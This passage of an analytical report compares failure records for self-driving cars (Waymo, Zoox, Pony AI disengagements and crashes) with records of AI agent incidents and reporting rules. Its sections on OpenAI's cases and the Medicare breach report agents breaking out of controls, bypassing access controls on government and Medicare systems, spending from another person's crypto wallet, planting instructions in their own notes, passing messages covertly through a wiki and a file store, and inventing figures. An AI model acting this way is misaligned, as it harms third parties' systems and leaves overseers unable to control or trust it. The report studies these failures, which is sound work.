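| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times Waymo's rate.

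The analysis also corrects for clustering. If disengagements were independent, the monthly counts would vary around the trend by a predictable amount. Waymo's counts had about twice the expected variance. A faulty software release or a new route could cause this by producing several disengagements in the same month. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error of Waymo's trend by √2.03, or 1.42. Before the correction, Waymo seemed to be improving slightly. Afterwards, the trend was indistinguishable from zero, and Pan and colleagues concluded that Waymo should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from zero after the correction.

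Accounting for mileage changed the order of the companies, while accounting for clustering only weakened a result that was already borderline (the uncorrected 95% interval just reached zero).

Even the corrected rates are a doubtful guide to which cars were safest. They count disengagements rather than crashes, and a nervous test driver will take over more often than a relaxed one. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016 in which people initiated about half of the disengagements. In a later sample of California reports, people initiated a quarter. Routes differ too, so some of Zoox's high rate could come from harder streets. The count also misses dangerous manoeuvres in which the driver did not take over.

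### Waymo's crashes

Crashes are a more direct measure of harm, and Waymo publishes them by severity. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) compared their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period:

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer |
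| Airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |

The first figure, a 94% reduction, is based on very few crashes. Waymo's safety website equates it to 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers over the same distance and about three for Waymo. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the true reduction between about 82% and 99%. This rough interval treats the human figure as exact. Waymo's charts show 95% intervals for its crash rates and leave out cities with too few miles for a comparison.

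Waymo had driven only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. At the average human rate across all of Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so even a fleet no safer than they are would have none about 30% of the time. For deaths, Waymo's total of 220 million miles is still short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires.

The human baseline is the most disputed part of the comparison. People do not report every minor crash, so the raw human figures are too low. Waymo (2023) argued for correcting them or comparing only crashes that a person would normally report, and for accounting for road type, traffic, weather and time of day. Each correction requires judgement, and Waymo has an interest in the result. The comparison for serious crashes is still fairly reliable, because people rarely leave a serious injury unreported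 and the gap is so large. If the true human number were 25 instead of 50, Waymo would still have had 88% fewer.

Outside researchers can check some of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people. But the institute points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes, but not miles driven, to the federal government. Waymo volunteers its mileage and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Hawkins, a transport journalist at The Verge, reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates considered Waymo's data incomplete too.

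Crash counts also leave out failures that happened to hurt nobody. A car that passes a stopped school bus isn't counted unless it hits someone.

### OpenAI's published cases

Language models and agents have no comparable record. OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaving agents after models it was testing escaped their controls in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Its list had grown to 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

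OpenAI marked two of the four newest cases "critical". In one of them, a research model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In a case not marked critical, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task.

The cases are most informative about detection. All four of the newest took place in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In the hospital case, a second model graded the agent's answers and marked some of them correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a grader that overlooks cheating during training rewards it and makes it more likely next time. If he is right, failures that go unnoticed in training become more frequent, so occurrence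 depends on detectability, although an FMEA worksheet implies that the two are independent.

The list does not provide a failure rate. OpenAI found some of the 19 cases by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but nobody knows how many failures the review missed. A single case can also cover many failures. In one, a model added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, and OpenAI published the 27 affected summaries it found as one case. Dividing 19 cases by one billion runs, which gives about one in 50 million, would therefore produce a figure that is close to meaningless.

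OpenAI also decides what to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a voluntary process in which any employee can flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer. These targets don't cover the months before anyone notices a case. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used the site as a message board. According to TechRadar, OpenAI responded to that criticism by saying that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

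According to 80,000 Hours, a careers and research non-profit, the AI evaluation organisation METR catalogued 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents inside AI companies knowingly overstepped their instructions. The counts of 44 and 19 cover different companies and periods and use different definitions, so neither can be used to check the other.

*“Not solved”* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the first six cases published under the new process all involved unreleased models or training runs, so most of this evidence is not strictly about products. Such models may lack the safeguards in customers' versions, and they may face harder tasks. The cases show what agents can do to real systems, but much less about how often a paying customer's agent does it.

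OpenAI says it has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. These changes are sensible, but counting later cases won't show whether they worked, because better monitoring could raise the number of recorded cases even as the agents improved.

### The Medicare breach

One OpenAI incident left an unusually detailed public record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

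OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

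The news took three months to reach the Prime Minister's office:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The Prime Minister's office finds out | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports, says the company found it while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, the breach might have remained a silent failure. OpenAI said it then waited because it wanted to give the agencies a complete account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to an inbox for public tips, where nobody read it for almost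 36 hours.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications of the Medicare breach as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. These judgements are compatible because severity can also depend on the harm a failure could have caused. The US military's 1980 standard rates a failure by its worst potential consequence, and an agent that can run commands on a health agency's server could do far more damage than this one did. A record that listed only actual harm would group the breach with trivial errors, such as a misspelled street name.

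The government now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Such a rule would shorten the 29 days. It would do little to shorten the 54 days unless companies also had to look for such incidents. It would also do little to shorten the nine days that were the government's own.

### Incident databases and medical device reports

Public databases cover many more companies. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project started in 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event. A team preparing an FMEA can search it for failures of similar products, which takes little effort and may turn up some that its members would not have thought of.

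The database can't show which products fail most often or whether AI is becoming more dangerous. A chatbot with a hundred million users will appear there more often than one with a thousand, and a strange failure by a famous company will attract more journalists than a dull one by a small supplier. Pan and colleagues accept incident descriptions as evidence for classifying causes but decline to estimate rates from them. They want registries to also publish the number of systems in use, the hours worked or the number of tool calls.

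In the United States, medical device manufacturers must by law tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE but warns readers not to use them to calculate failure rates or compare devices, because many events go unreported, the cause may be unconfirmed, and the reports don't include how often people used the device.

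Failures involving AI can be harder to notice than those of other medical devices. A nurse can see that an infusion pump is broken, but a doctor who misses a tumour after an AI tool has called the scan normal may learn of the mistake a year later, if at all. The doctor may then see it as a human error rather than a device failure. Software that only summarises records may also fall outside the rules for medical devices. A low number of reports about an AI tool is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

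### Serious-incident reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the date that applies to a given system may have changed.

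The duty for the most capable general-purpose models is already in force. Since August 2025, the providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's power to fine them began a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives deadlines for the first report:

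| Consequence | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The report should describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and, as far as the company knows them, the root cause and any related near misses. This is most of the information a FRACAS needs. The code does not require usage figures, so the AI Office will receive incident counts and will have to find out some other way how much people had used the model.

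The deadlines run from when the company learns of the model's involvement. If the Medicare breach had happened in an EU country and the rule for cybersecurity breaches had applied, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. But the rule might not have applied, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agent was internal. It is unclear how far the exemption covers a test that damages somebody else's computers, and many of OpenAI's published cases raise the same question.

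### Predicted and observed failures

Evaluators can check the predictions of panels and benchmarks against field records. The best direct comparison is still the hospital study by Shebl and colleagues, in which both groups failed to identify omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often.

Made-up answers are a failure that AI benchmarks test for and that has also caused trouble in use. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained non-existent references and an invented court quotation. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model that couldn't find a company's earnings figures made them up, much as agents did in the fault-injection tests by Kaynar and colleagues.

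Other cases fit the published lists poorly. OpenAI's models used an internal file store to pass requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. None of the 14 failure modes in MAST covers this kind of unwanted cooperation, because they concern agents that fail to cooperate. The AI-FMEA does include a row on breaking out of a test environment, but several agents had already done so, which makes the row more a record of past failures than a prediction.

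Errors of omission may be the largest mismatch between recorded failures and actual ones. They caused most of the severe errors in the NOHARM medical benchmark, yet all the cases above involve something an AI system did. A wrong fare can lead to a lawsuit, but a patient who never hears about a useful test doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Omissions are recorded when a form makes them visible. Hospital staff reported omitted doses because a drug chart has a space for each dose. A hospital could do the same for AI summaries by requiring an entry for allergies, even if the entry is "none recorded".

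None of these comparisons tests whether a benchmark's failure rate predicts how often failures occur in use. That test would require the benchmark's failure rate on a particular task, the number of failures on the same task in use, and the number of times people performed it. Pan and colleagues know of no public repository with such data for agents.

### Failures that leave no record

Developers can search for failures that nobody reported. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the company uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood got worse. The judges then consider whether the model did something wrong, and the company groups the results into themes. This can uncover failures that no one anticipated. It works less well for silent failures, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to be annoyed.

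OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its automatic monitor for agents can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The number of flags is therefore not a reliable count of failures.

Two incomplete lists of failures can give a rough estimate of how many failures are on neither list. Biologists use this method to count fish. Suppose a monitor finds 40 failures in a month of an agent's work, users report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the users' 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all failures, the total is 40/0.4 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different failures, so about 42 are on neither list.

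The estimate assumes that a failure's chance of being on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. But obvious failures are likely to be on both lists and subtle ones on neither, so the true number is probably higher than 100. The method also can't count a kind of failure that neither search can find.

Failure records don't include harms that haven't happened yet, and a clean record over a million tasks can't rule out a disaster that happens once in ten million. Near misses such as the Medicare breach are useful because they show that the first steps of a disaster can occur even when the last one hasn't. A company should investigate near misses as seriously as it would the disaster, and record how much work its agents were doing at the time.
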